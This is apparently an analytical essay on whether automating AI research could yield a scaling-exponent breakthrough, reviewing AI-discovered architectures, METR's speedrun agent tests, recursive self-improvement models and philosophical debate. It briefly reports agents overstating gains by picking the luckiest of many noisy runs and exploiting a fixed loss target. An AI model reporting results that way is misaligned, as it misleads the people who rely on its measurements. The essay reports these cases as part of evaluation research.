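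*ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports the same number of experiments, the same 105 architectures and the same gain, so it seems to describe the same search and doesn't count as an independent reproduction. Xu and colleagues repeated a shorter version of the search twice with a different language model, and it improved at a similar rate each time. Those repeats suggest that the search process is reliable, but they don't test whether any of the 105 designs scales better.

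The claim by Pepe and colleagues is more relevant because it directly concerns the rate of scaling. Scripps AI Enablement's *AIRA (AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design)*, a summary of their work, reports that AIRAformer-C scales 54 percent faster than Llama 3.2 and 71 percent faster than the best transformer from Composer, another search system. It also reports that a second design, AIRAhybrid-C, scales 23 percent faster than a modified version of Nemotron-2 and 37 percent faster than Composer's best hybrid.

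If "54 percent faster" refers to the scaling exponent, the discovery would be remarkable. An exponent of 0.093 would rise to 0.143, so halving the reducible loss would take about 130 times the compute instead of about 1,700 times. By comparison, the change from the LSTM to the early transformer raised the exponent by only about a third. But the phrase could also mean that loss fell faster over the range of compute tested. A design that performs unusually badly at small scale can improve faster without ever overtaking the baseline.

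At a billion parameters and with a fixed amount of training text, AIRAformer-D and AIRAhybrid-D improved accuracy over Llama 3.2 by 2.4 and 3.8 percent. These gains don't establish whether AIRAformer-C scales better, because it is a different design. If AIRAformer-C has a much better exponent, it should eventually outperform both Llama 3.2 and AIRAformer-D by a wide margin as compute grows. Another group could test this with a series of larger runs, but Scripps AI Enablement lists the code as not released.

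Liu, An and colleagues (2026) describe the newest case, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*. They gave 16 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra different scientific backgrounds, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems, and let them share experimental results. Over 80 rounds, the agents produced 63 designs that the researchers could train and evaluate. The best was CFDN, a modification of the existing design Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2).

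GDN2 stores what it has read in a fixed-size matrix. CFDN adds a vector that supplies the same context to every query. When the combined memory makes a wrong prediction, CFDN corrects the vector first, then adjusts the matrix to correct the remaining error. The agents reached this order by building on one another's work. One agent added the vector, drawing on a published idea, and others refined it. A later version corrected the matrix first, which improved text prediction but worsened reasoning and retrieval, so another agent reversed the order.

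Liu and colleagues then trained CFDN and GDN2 at about nine times the size used in the search, with equal compute for both designs.

| Measure | GDN2, 150 million | CFDN, 150 million | GDN2, 1.3 billion | CFDN, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText perplexity (lower is better) | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| LAMBADA perplexity (lower is better) | 54.74 | 52.33 | 11.22 | 11.04 |
| Common-sense accuracy, percent | 43.60 | 43.29 | 52.65 | 54.53 |
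| Synthetic retrieval accuracy, percent | 25.79 | 29.76 | 66.86 | 67.29 |

At the larger size, CFDN's lead in retrieval almost disappears, but it goes from slightly behind to ahead in common-sense reasoning. Its lead in text prediction narrows, with the loss gap on WikiText falling from 0.032 to 0.020, but the gap would narrow in much the same way if CFDN's gain were a constant factor.

GDN2's improvement between the two sizes gives a rough estimate of the compute saving. If WikiText had no irreducible loss, GDN2 would need about 16 percent more compute to match CFDN at the smaller size and 12 percent more at the larger. If the irreducible loss were 1.9, it would need about 13 and 15 percent more. Whether the saving grows or shrinks with size therefore depends on the assumed irreducible loss, which can't be estimated from only two sizes.

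All the models used the same optimiser settings, which followed those in the GDN2 paper and so probably suit GDN2 reasonably well. That makes a badly tuned baseline less of a concern here than in many optimiser papers. However, the search chose CFDN from designs trained with those settings, so it may have selected one that happened to suit them. Liu and colleagues also compared CFDN only with other linear-attention designs, so even a growing advantage over GDN2 wouldn't establish that CFDN scales better than the transformer.

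### Faster training at a fixed size

Other agents try to make a small training run faster, mainly in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight processors. The contest began with a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, classified the contest's first 77 records. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. They adopted many known techniques, including the squared activation function that Primer's search had found.

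Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. Two improved low-level code for the processors, one changed how the processors share work and how layers connect, and one adjusted the training schedule. Station, the agent behind the last record, also noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings for months. METR considers all four real improvements but none a deep idea, though it cautions that four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. People invented Muon, the contest's most influential contribution, which developers later used to train large models such as Kimi K2.

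In July 2026, METR (2026) ran its own agents on the speedrun, spending up to $10,000 on each run. The agents started from record 78, which took about 86 seconds. When METR re-ran their solutions, it found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5 percent faster and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1 percent faster. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared in the re-runs because the models had only selected the luckiest results from many noisy runs.

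METR compared these gains with the cost of human work. It used interviews with contributors and an AI model's estimates to put the labour cost of each 1 percent improvement at very roughly $2,500. At that rate, Opus 4.8 was as cost-effective as people up to a budget of about $3,300, and GPT-5.5 up to about $2,300. METR calls this budget the expenditure horizon. The horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120 if the labour cost of each 1 percent improvement is only $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if it is $10,000.

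The contest's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and would have accepted about 60 percent of the speed-up from Opus 4.8 and 50 percent from GPT-5.5. He particularly liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data. But he described the work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought it would be less useful for other models. Some changes exploited the exact target, for example by stopping as soon as the loss reached it. The speedrun has a single fixed target, so even a large improvement can't show how the gain would change with scale.

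Agents have done much better on less heavily optimised programs. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave agents a small training program and asked them to reduce one resource at a time, such as memory, training text or the number of parameters. Each modified version trained for ten minutes on one processor and had to keep its prediction error below a set limit. The best agents cut the model from 50.3 million parameters to 13.2 million, and the training text needed to reach the limit from 399 million tokens to 152 million. A conventional tuning program, limited to a preset list of settings, reached 26.4 million parameters and 388 million tokens, so adjusting those settings doesn't fully explain the agents' gains.

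The limit was slightly looser than the original program's result, so the agents made part of these savings by accepting a slightly worse model. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a search that aimed for better predictions and could combine the earlier discoveries. After an hour of training, the resulting model had a training loss of 2.544, compared with 2.617 for the original program at equal compute. It also did better on text it hadn't trained on. Several of the ideas, including a transformer that reuses the same block of layers, closely resemble published ones. The final comparison used only one model size, so the gain could grow, stay constant or fade in a larger model.

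The two studies' results may differ more because of the baselines than the agents. METR's agents gained about 1 percent on a program that contributors had spent nearly two years improving. Chen and colleagues used newer agents (Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra) and different targets, so this isn't a clean comparison. Still, a forecaster who sees an agent make a large improvement should ask how much work people had already put into the baseline.

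Some AI discoveries can't change the scaling exponent. METR mentions AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, as an example of AI speeding up the low-level programs that run on processors. The faster programs do the same calculations in less time, so developers can do more training, but the loss they get from a given number of operations stays the same.

*SLDBench v2* (2026) tests whether agents can discover the formulas that describe how existing models scale. A more accurate formula could help researchers predict the results of large runs or detect a gain that grows with compute, but it wouldn't make the underlying method more efficient.

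### Which conditions each case meets

In this table, "none reported" means that none of the studies discussed here describes an independent reproduction.

| Case | AI system found it | Well-tuned baseline at several scales | Advantage grew with scale | Outsiders reproduced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primer | Yes, by evolutionary search | Several scales, but default settings | No, constant factor at the best model sizes | Partly; others adopted the squared activation |
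| Lion | Yes, by program search | Yes, in later benchmarks | No, it fell further behind AdamW | Outsiders tested it and found no lasting speed advantage |
| ASI-Arch | Yes | Three sizes, with uneven amounts of text | Not shown | None reported |
| AIRAformer-C | Yes | Compared with Llama 3.2; tuning unclear | Claimed | None reported; code not released |
| CFDN | Yes | Two sizes, with shared settings | Unclear | None reported |
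| Agents' speedrun records | Yes, with people | Strong baseline, one target | Not tested | Accepted as official records |
| METR's speedrun agents | Yes | Strong baseline, one target | Not tested | None reported |
| *Auto-Research Arena* | Yes | One size in the final comparison | Not tested | None reported |

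## Would automating AI research make a breakthrough more likely?

Automating AI research would probably speed up ordinary improvements a lot. It would probably also make a scaling breakthrough more likely, but how much more likely is far less clear. Economists have modelled the speed-up in some detail but have hardly modelled breakthroughs, so their models give little basis for predicting whether an AI system will find a better scaling exponent.

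### How progress could feed itself

The best-known case for a dramatic speed-up is Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It examines what would happen if AI systems could do every task in AI research while the supply of computer hardware stayed fixed. Better systems would do more research, which would produce better systems. But researchers find the easy ideas first, so each improvement takes more work than the last.

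A toy model shows how a growing AI workforce competes with the growing difficulty of research. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, two researchers need 3 months to write the next six papers, and four researchers need 4.5 months to write the 18 after that, so progress slows down. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and then about 1.1 months, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Progress speeds up only if this factor is below two, because each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce.

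Forethought summarises this with r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. In the long run, r is about 0.6 in the slowing example and 1.7 in the accelerating one. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r - 1) times as long as the one before, so the pace is steady when r = 1. When r is above 1, AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute.

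If the first doubling took a month and r were 3, the next four would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If r were 0.7, they would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even with that slowdown, the five doublings would produce a 32-fold improvement in about ten months.

The argument explicitly assumes that improvements continue at their usual pace, with no sudden jumps. A self-sustaining acceleration therefore doesn't require a scaling breakthrough, and evidence that r is above one isn't evidence that a breakthrough is coming.

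### What the returns have been

Researchers can estimate r before full automation by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They usually approximate effort by the number of researchers. Forethought collected estimates from several fields, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) adds newer ones for language models.

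| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Forethought |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Not given | Forethought |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Not given | Forethought |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 | Not given | Forethought |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Tadepalli |
| Language models, earlier estimate | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Tadepalli |
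| Language models, cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Tadepalli |

Most of the central estimates are only slightly above one, and most of the ranges include values below one. Forethought raises its own best guess to between 1 and 4, because those estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run and new abilities that don't show up as efficiency. It then lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, a range that covers both a clear slowdown and a clear acceleration.

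The reduction for fixed hardware matters a great deal. Compute grew quickly throughout the periods these estimates are based on, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the added compute. Researchers may also have kept finding easy improvements because each new scale of compute let them use methods that nobody had tried at that scale. With fixed hardware, those easy improvements would run out.

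### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop is already strong enough today, while people still do much of the research. In their model, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, which is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent. Progress accelerates by itself if

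return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The return to research is the same quantity as r. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year and they assume research inputs have too.

They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. They therefore estimate how capability responds to efficiency from the slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index against the natural logarithm of training compute, which is 6.5. At that slope, doubling compute adds about 4.5 points to the index, and one extra point takes about a sixth more compute or a sixth more efficiency.

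With a return of 1, research effort has to grow as fast as efficiency to keep progress steady, so each extra ECI point must add enough research effort to produce the next one. That requires an elasticity of about 0.15, since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so by this estimate it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

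When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, studies had not conclusively found that AI benefited engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff surveyed more recently estimated that AI made them about four times as fast. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, so the measured figure is about 0.09, which gives the whole loop a strength of about 0.56. For the strength to reach 1, the speed-up over those 16 points would have had to be about twelvefold.

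This is compatible with Forethought's analysis, which describes a different stage of automation. In the toy model, AI does all the research, so doubling efficiency doubles the workforce. At a loop strength of 0.56, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about 48 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think this response is growing as models improve, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

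### How much the calibration can bear

The fourfold speed-up is the weakest input. It comes from people's impressions of their own work, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. It also concerns Claude Mythos Preview, while the index score they use is for a different model. Faster engineering isn't the same as more research effort, since research also needs ideas and experiments. On the other hand, an average over 16 points could hide a much stronger response to the most recent points.

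They also suggest estimating the response of research effort to capability from spending. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, this response should equal the share of the budget spent on running AI systems, multiplied by a number they put between 0.15 and 0.3. That share would have to be at least half to reach the threshold. No company publishes this share. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding systems grew 100-fold in six months, but it may still be small if it started out tiny.

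The return to research is also uncertain enough to reverse the conclusion. Some estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues collect are far from a tripling each year. If efficiency improved tenfold a year and research inputs still tripled, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 0.07, so the loop would already be strong enough. If efficiency improved only 1.5-fold a year, the estimate for small-scale training, the threshold would be about 0.42. The small-scale figure deserves more attention than it gets, because the definition of self-sustaining acceleration holds compute fixed, and progress at a fixed scale has apparently been slow.

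So the product, 0.56, is best read as a rough guess that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining. It is mainly useful for showing which measurements would change that conclusion.

### More researchers or better ones

Most of these models treat a large number of weaker researchers as equivalent to a smaller number of stronger ones. Tadepalli points out that the standard model therefore implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. That is hard to believe, especially for a breakthrough. A crowd of students could tune settings faster than one expert, but it might never propose a new architecture.

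Tadepalli separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much work it does per unit of compute. Both have to improve quickly. If AI only becomes more efficient at the tasks it already does, the tasks left to humans limit the pace of research. If it only learns new tasks, the company has to spread the same compute over more of them.

He estimates the growth in AI's share of tasks from METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when a model completes it half the time. In his fit, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work that still needs people. At those rates, the share seems to be growing more than fast enough to meet its condition. Efficiency is close to the dividing line, with returns of 1.07. Both conditions held in 49 percent of his simulations, which drew the uncertain inputs at random from their plausible ranges.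 He warns that this figure isn't the probability that the acceleration will happen.

The separation still doesn't capture the skill that a search for a new paradigm would need most, which is choosing research directions. If an AI system became better than any person at this, Tadepalli's model would count that only as more efficient work on one task. He acknowledges that the model leaves out an acceleration driven by superhuman research taste, which is close to what happens in scenarios such as *AI 2027*.

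### Better algorithms that need more compute

All of these calculations treat better algorithms as a substitute for compute, and scale-dependent gains break that assumption. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues compare two simple rules. In one, capability equals algorithm quality A multiplied by training compute T. In the other, algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them:

capability = min(A, T) × T

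Suppose A and T are both 100, so both rules give a capability of 10,000. Automated researchers then raise A to 10,000 while compute stays the same.

| Algorithms A | Compute T | Capability if A × T | Capability if min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Under the simple product, the better algorithms raise capability 100-fold at once. Under the other rule, they change nothing until the company gets more compute, so they can't contribute to an acceleration while compute is fixed. If compute then grows tenfold, capability rises 100-fold, compared with tenfold under the old algorithms.

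The second rule is deliberately extreme. Cunningham and colleagues say that Gundlach's group showed "conclusively" that the simple product is wrong, but that word is too strong because the result was extrapolated from very small models. The effect of a better exponent falls somewhere between the two rules, because a developer immediately gets whatever the new method saves at its current budget but gains nothing more from the better exponent until that budget grows.

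A good reply to the pessimistic rule is that past discoveries may have favoured large scales because companies expected to keep scaling up. Economists use the term directed technical change for this tendency of researchers to look for inventions that suit the resources they expect to have. A company with rapidly growing compute has little reason to perfect small training runs. If compute stopped growing, or if an AI system had to improve itself on a fixed budget, research might turn to methods that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A rapid acceleration would then still be possible.

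The reply is plausible, though nobody has tested how far researchers could redirect the search. But if it is right, it makes only a fast acceleration more likely, not a better exponent. Researchers on a fixed budget would want the largest saving at that budget, whether or not the saving grew at budgets they could never reach. Someone who expects compute to keep growing has more reason to look for a better exponent.

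Compute probably won't stay fixed. More capable systems bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback loop in a later version of their model, and cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. That growth would make scale-dependent methods more useful, but how quickly would depend on factories and power stations as well as software.

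### Experiments as the scarce input

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on any field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. If experiments take half of a research project's time and AI makes everything else instant, the project still takes half as long as before.

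The answer mainly depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this using the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, a company can make up for scarce compute by adding researchers, but if it is below 1, scarce compute eventually limits progress no matter how many researchers there are.

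If a research programme that depends equally on compute and labour gets 100 times as much labour but no more compute, its output rises about 30-fold when the elasticity of substitution between the two is 2. When the elasticity is 0.5, output roughly doubles, and no amount of further labour would raise it above twice its original level.

Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily compute can substitute for researchers, and got opposite results under two assumptions. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Those trends alone give an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which suggests that labour and compute are good substitutes. But the largest models also grew, so if researchers need experiments near the size of those models, each experiment became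 more expensive relative to a researcher. The estimated elasticity is then -0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true fraction was different but constant, the estimates would change little, but if it changed much over the decade, both could be wrong.

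Forethought replies that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a new method trains a model of a given quality with a tenth of the compute, the same hardware can run ten times as many experiments at that quality. AI researchers could also catch bugs before a run starts, stop unpromising runs early and learn more from each result. These are good points about experiments of a fixed size, but they don't help if experiments must be a certain fraction of the size of the best models, because a better algorithm increases the effective size of those models by the same factor.

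### How much compute past discoveries took

Past innovations suggest that a breakthrough may not require large experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. About half needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half could have been done on eight of Nvidia's H100 processors, a tiny fraction of what a large AI company owns.

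The transformer is the most relevant case because it is the one architecture that probably improved the exponent. Training all the models in the original paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations, on a single machine with eight older processors. That is about 1/300 of the compute that Gundlach's group took as typical for training a notable model in 2023. A laboratory full of automated researchers could run many experiments of that size.

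However, Barnett counted only the experiments that appeared in the successful papers, which leaves out failed ideas, the earlier work each paper built on, and most of the later runs that showed a method still worked in large models. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, and such changes can't alter the exponent. Among innovations that did take substantial compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, a typical one would take about 10^24 operations by 2028.

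The transformer may also have been unusually easy to recognise as a breakthrough, because it beat its rivals at translation in those first small experiments. A method that outperformed the transformer only at a much larger scale would have looked like a failure on the same machine.

### Recognising a better exponent

Even the transformer looked only several times better than the LSTM in the small tests by Gundlach's group. A method that at first performs worse than existing ones at small scale is much easier to miss.

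Suppose a company has 10^21 operations to spend on testing ideas. It could run 10,000 tests of 10^17 operations, or ten tests of 10^20. Suppose the method with an exponent of 0.12 matches the transformer at 10^20 operations. In the small tests, it needs almost five times as much compute as the transformer to reach the same loss, so a search that keeps only the best results would discard it. Automated researchers could supply 10,000 ideas more easily than people could, but if they ran only the small tests, they would quickly reject a method that beats the transformer above 10^20 operations.

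They could instead rank ideas by how performance improves with compute. Testing each method at 10^15, 10^16 and 10^17 operations takes only about 11 percent more compute than testing it at 10^17 alone. Over that range, the new method's disadvantage would shrink from about 13-fold to about fivefold, which strongly suggests that it will eventually become the better method. Gundlach's group detected the transformer's steeper curve with models of under 30 million parameters, so small experiments can reveal a better exponent if the researcher fits a curve.

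Small tests would also produce many false positives. A badly tuned design can improve quickly just because it started badly, and some real advantages fade in larger models, as they did for several optimisers. A search that picks the steepest of 10,000 noisy curves will mostly pick errors. Someone has to check the leading candidates at a much larger scale, and the budget allows only ten such checks. AI labour makes ideas and small tests plentiful, but it doesn't reduce the compute each check needs.

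How much automation would help depends on whether researchers can predict which ideas will work. *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, a draft essay (Cunningham, 2025), compares research to a search over a hidden landscape. If every point has a random height, intelligence doesn't help and only the number of tests matters. If nearby points have similar heights, or the landscape has some other pattern, a good researcher can infer where to look. Research on scaling seems to have some pattern, since Cagnetta's group could predict a data exponent largely from the statistics of text. An AI system that extended such a theory to new architectures could narrow 10,000 ideas to a few worth a large test, which would contribute much more than running all 10,000 tests.

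### Low-hanging fruit

Current agents seem better at running many tests than at choosing which ones to run. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot picks all the fruit up to a certain height and then has little left to do. More robots of the same kind would pick that fruit sooner but would not reach any higher.

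The model matches the results of METR's speedrun test. The agents made gains cheaply at first, but these levelled off after a few thousand dollars, well before the returns to human work did. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that spending more on running agents adds little to research once the easy improvements are gone.

The obvious reply is that agents are becoming more capable, since only the newer models in METR's test made lasting improvements. Each new generation could find improvements that were too hard for the last, and progress would come in bursts as new models appeared. A burst could help train the next generation if the gains were large enough.

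It isn't obvious how hard a scaling breakthrough would be to find. The transformer was simple enough for a small team to build and test on one machine, so an AI system that can't do anything especially deep may be able to find the next breakthrough. Or the next one may be simple to describe but almost impossible to recognise, for the reasons above. A more capable system would help if the difficulty is in having the idea, but more compute would help more if the difficulty is in confirming it at scale.

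### Faster progress and the chance of a breakthrough

Forecasters could agree on how much research AI will do and still disagree about how likely a breakthrough is. As an invented example, suppose that at today's pace there is a 5 percent chance each year that someone finds a scaling breakthrough, and that automation then gives the field ten times as much research labour. If the chance depends only on labour, each year now contains ten years' worth of search, and the chance rises to about 40 percent. If experiments limit research so that output can only double, the chance rises to about 10 percent. If the chance depends only on the number of large tests, and automation doesn't increase that number, it stays at 5 percent.

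Automation may also speed up the wrong parts of research, producing a burst of rapid progress without a breakthrough. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making models run faster, and less where it takes many, as with new architectures. They show that progress can stall if both kinds of improvement are necessary. Suppose total compute is the sum of what two processes use, and each has an efficiency of 100, for an overall efficiency of 50. If AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the overall efficiency rises only to 99, and no further improvement to that process could take it past 100.

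Automated researchers would improve the established design, the transformer, by tuning its settings and rewriting its software far more thoroughly than people have. A new architecture would start with none of that work, so it would have to overcome a larger handicap before anyone noticed a better scaling exponent. A company could correct for this by tuning both designs equally, but that takes compute and a willingness to keep working on the design that is performing worse.

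There are also good reasons to expect automation to help. If AI takes over routine engineering, human researchers can spend more time on the problems it can't solve, including architecture, and test ideas that nobody had time to implement. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that a system built to improve benchmark scores might come across a method that learns from far less data, even if nobody had asked for one. These arguments make it likely that automation raises the chance of a breakthrough, but none includes a measurement of how much.

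A breakthrough could also come first and strengthen the loop. Assuming that the ECI follows the logarithm of the error rate, a new method that raised the exponent from 0.093 to 0.12 would also raise the response of capability to efficiency in the calibration from 6.5 to about 8.4. The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration would then fall from 0.15 to about 0.12, still above the current estimate of 0.09.

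## Can a forecast be evidence-based before anyone has seen the breakthrough?

A forecast of a scaling breakthrough can rest on evidence before anyone has seen one, as long as that evidence would probably look different if the forecast were wrong. Philosophers and economists were debating this long before today's language models, mostly in relation to the broader claim that AI will improve itself faster and faster. Their arguments support faster research much more strongly than a better scaling exponent.

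### What counts as evidence

Direct evidence would be an AI system finding a method that measurably scales better, which no published result yet shows. Indirect evidence makes such a discovery more likely without being an example of it. The transformer's steeper curve is indirect evidence because it suggests that a new architecture can improve the exponent. Theories that leave room for better methods also count, as do experiments in which agents find smaller gains. A bare possibility is something that nothing known rules out. For example, nobody has proved that the transformer's exponent is the best possible, but that alone is no reason to expect a better one by 2030.

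Indirect evidence varies a lot in strength. An observation supports a forecast to the extent that it is more likely if the forecast is true than if it is false. Suppose someone gives a 10 percent chance that an AI system will find a scaling breakthrough by 2030, and agents then find another constant-factor gain. If the chance of seeing that gain was 90 percent if the breakthrough is coming and 60 percent if it isn't, the forecast should rise to about 14 percent. If instead an agent's method shows an advantage that grows over four model sizes, and the two chances were 30 percent and 3 percent, the forecast should rise to about 53 percent. These figures are invented, but most published results on agents are closer to the weaker case.

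### A rule that is too strict and one that is too loose

A forecast can rest on evidence before anyone has seen what it predicts. Yudkowsky (2008) points out in *The Weak Inside View* that engineers could plot the path of the first moon rocket before its launch, because they could predict each part of the problem precisely. A stricter rule would dismiss any forecast of something nobody has seen as speculation. This rule has some appeal because future discoveries are easy to make up and hard to refute. But applied consistently, it would rule out forecasts that almost everyone accepts, like the rocket's path, and it would also count against sceptics. Nobody has seen the research of 2030, so a forecast that AI systems will have found nothing by then would have no evidence behind it either.

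Forecasters can have only indirect evidence for a discovery that nobody has made yet. The permissive view that any such evidence should count is too lenient, because it sets no minimum strength. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) lists several forecasts of very capable machines, including Good's. The novelist Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and Yudkowsky once expected a singularity, another name for Good's intelligence explosion, by 2021. Good's and Yudkowsky's dates have both passed. Yudkowsky had extrapolated from real trends in computer hardware, and he later abandoned the estimate. Chalmers thinks that many of AI's failed predictions were not obviously unreasonable at the time, and that their failure should make later forecasters revise their assumptions.

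A forecast can mislead even when it rests on good data. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, another philosopher, David Thorstad (2024), describes a famous 1960 model of the world's population. If the accelerating growth of that period had continued, the population would have become infinite by 2026. He cites a projection that it will instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The 1960 forecast gave a date and drew on decades of observations of a measured quantity, but there was no good reason to think that the growth would last.

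Neither rule works, then. Indirect evidence can justify a forecast, but how strongly depends on how well the evidence fits the particular claim.

### Chalmers and the extendible method

Chalmers turned Good's argument into explicit premises:

- There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
- If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
- If there is AI of that kind, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

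He allows centuries for the first premise to come true and decades for each of the others, and accepts that a war or a ban could prevent this.

The step beyond human intelligence relies on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get a more intelligent system. Having children produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents can't improve the process to get a genius. Copying a brain in software isn't clearly extendible either, since a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. If AI comes from an extendible method, a more intelligent system follows almost by definition, so the argument depends on whether AI will come from such a method.

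Today's language models fit Chalmers's description of an extendible method well, since developers can extend them by adding compute. But adding compute moves them along the existing scaling curve, so someone could accept all his claims about extendible methods and still expect the transformer's scaling exponent to stay at 0.093 forever.

The last premise needs a stronger assumption, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the 49th generation is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. If each gain is half the previous one, the total gain stays small, as it would for Good's machines. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his conclusion,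 but he suspects that small gains in ability would lead to large breakthroughs. He gives the example of Alan Turing, who he thinks was only slightly better at design than the average person but designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important.

Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when researchers had used up few of the easy ideas, so it can't show that returns would stay high through many rounds of improvement. He also questions whether the difference in design ability was small, since Turing's work is a reason to think his ability was far above average. Thorstad is right on both points. The transformer is a weak precedent for a similar reason, because we can't infer from one success in 2017 whether the next improvement in the exponent will be as easy to find.

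Chalmers also notes that an ability that amplifies itself might not improve other abilities, a difficulty that matters more for scaling than for intelligence in general. AI systems could get steadily better at programming, and so at building better programmers, without becoming much better at science. He thinks enough abilities would improve together to make the result interesting, but he calls the extent of the connection an open question. In AI research, an agent that writes faster code for processors may be no better at inventing architectures. Evidence that agents are improving at engineering therefore supports forecasts of a scaling breakthrough only to the extent that the two skills improve together, which nobody has measured.

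In 2010, Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI by 2100 at a little over 50% and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He asked opponents to identify which obstacle would stop the process and proponents to show that none would.

### Thorstad and the burden of proof

Thorstad puts more of the burden on proponents of the claim that self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He calls this claim extraordinary, meaning that it has a low probability before anyone considers the specific arguments for it. Its defenders therefore need to give strong evidence, and showing that such growth is physically possible isn't enough.

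The less probable a claim is to begin with, the more evidence it needs. Suppose an observation is ten times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. If the claim's probability was 1 percent, the observation raises it to only about 9 percent, but if it was 20 percent, the observation raises it to about 71 percent.

The claim that someone will find a scaling breakthrough is much weaker than the one Thorstad criticizes. It requires only one new method, and people have probably found two already, so it isn't extraordinary in his sense. The claim becomes less probable if an AI system has to find the method, and to do so by a particular date. But a forecaster still doesn't have to start from the very low probability that suits a prediction of godlike machines.

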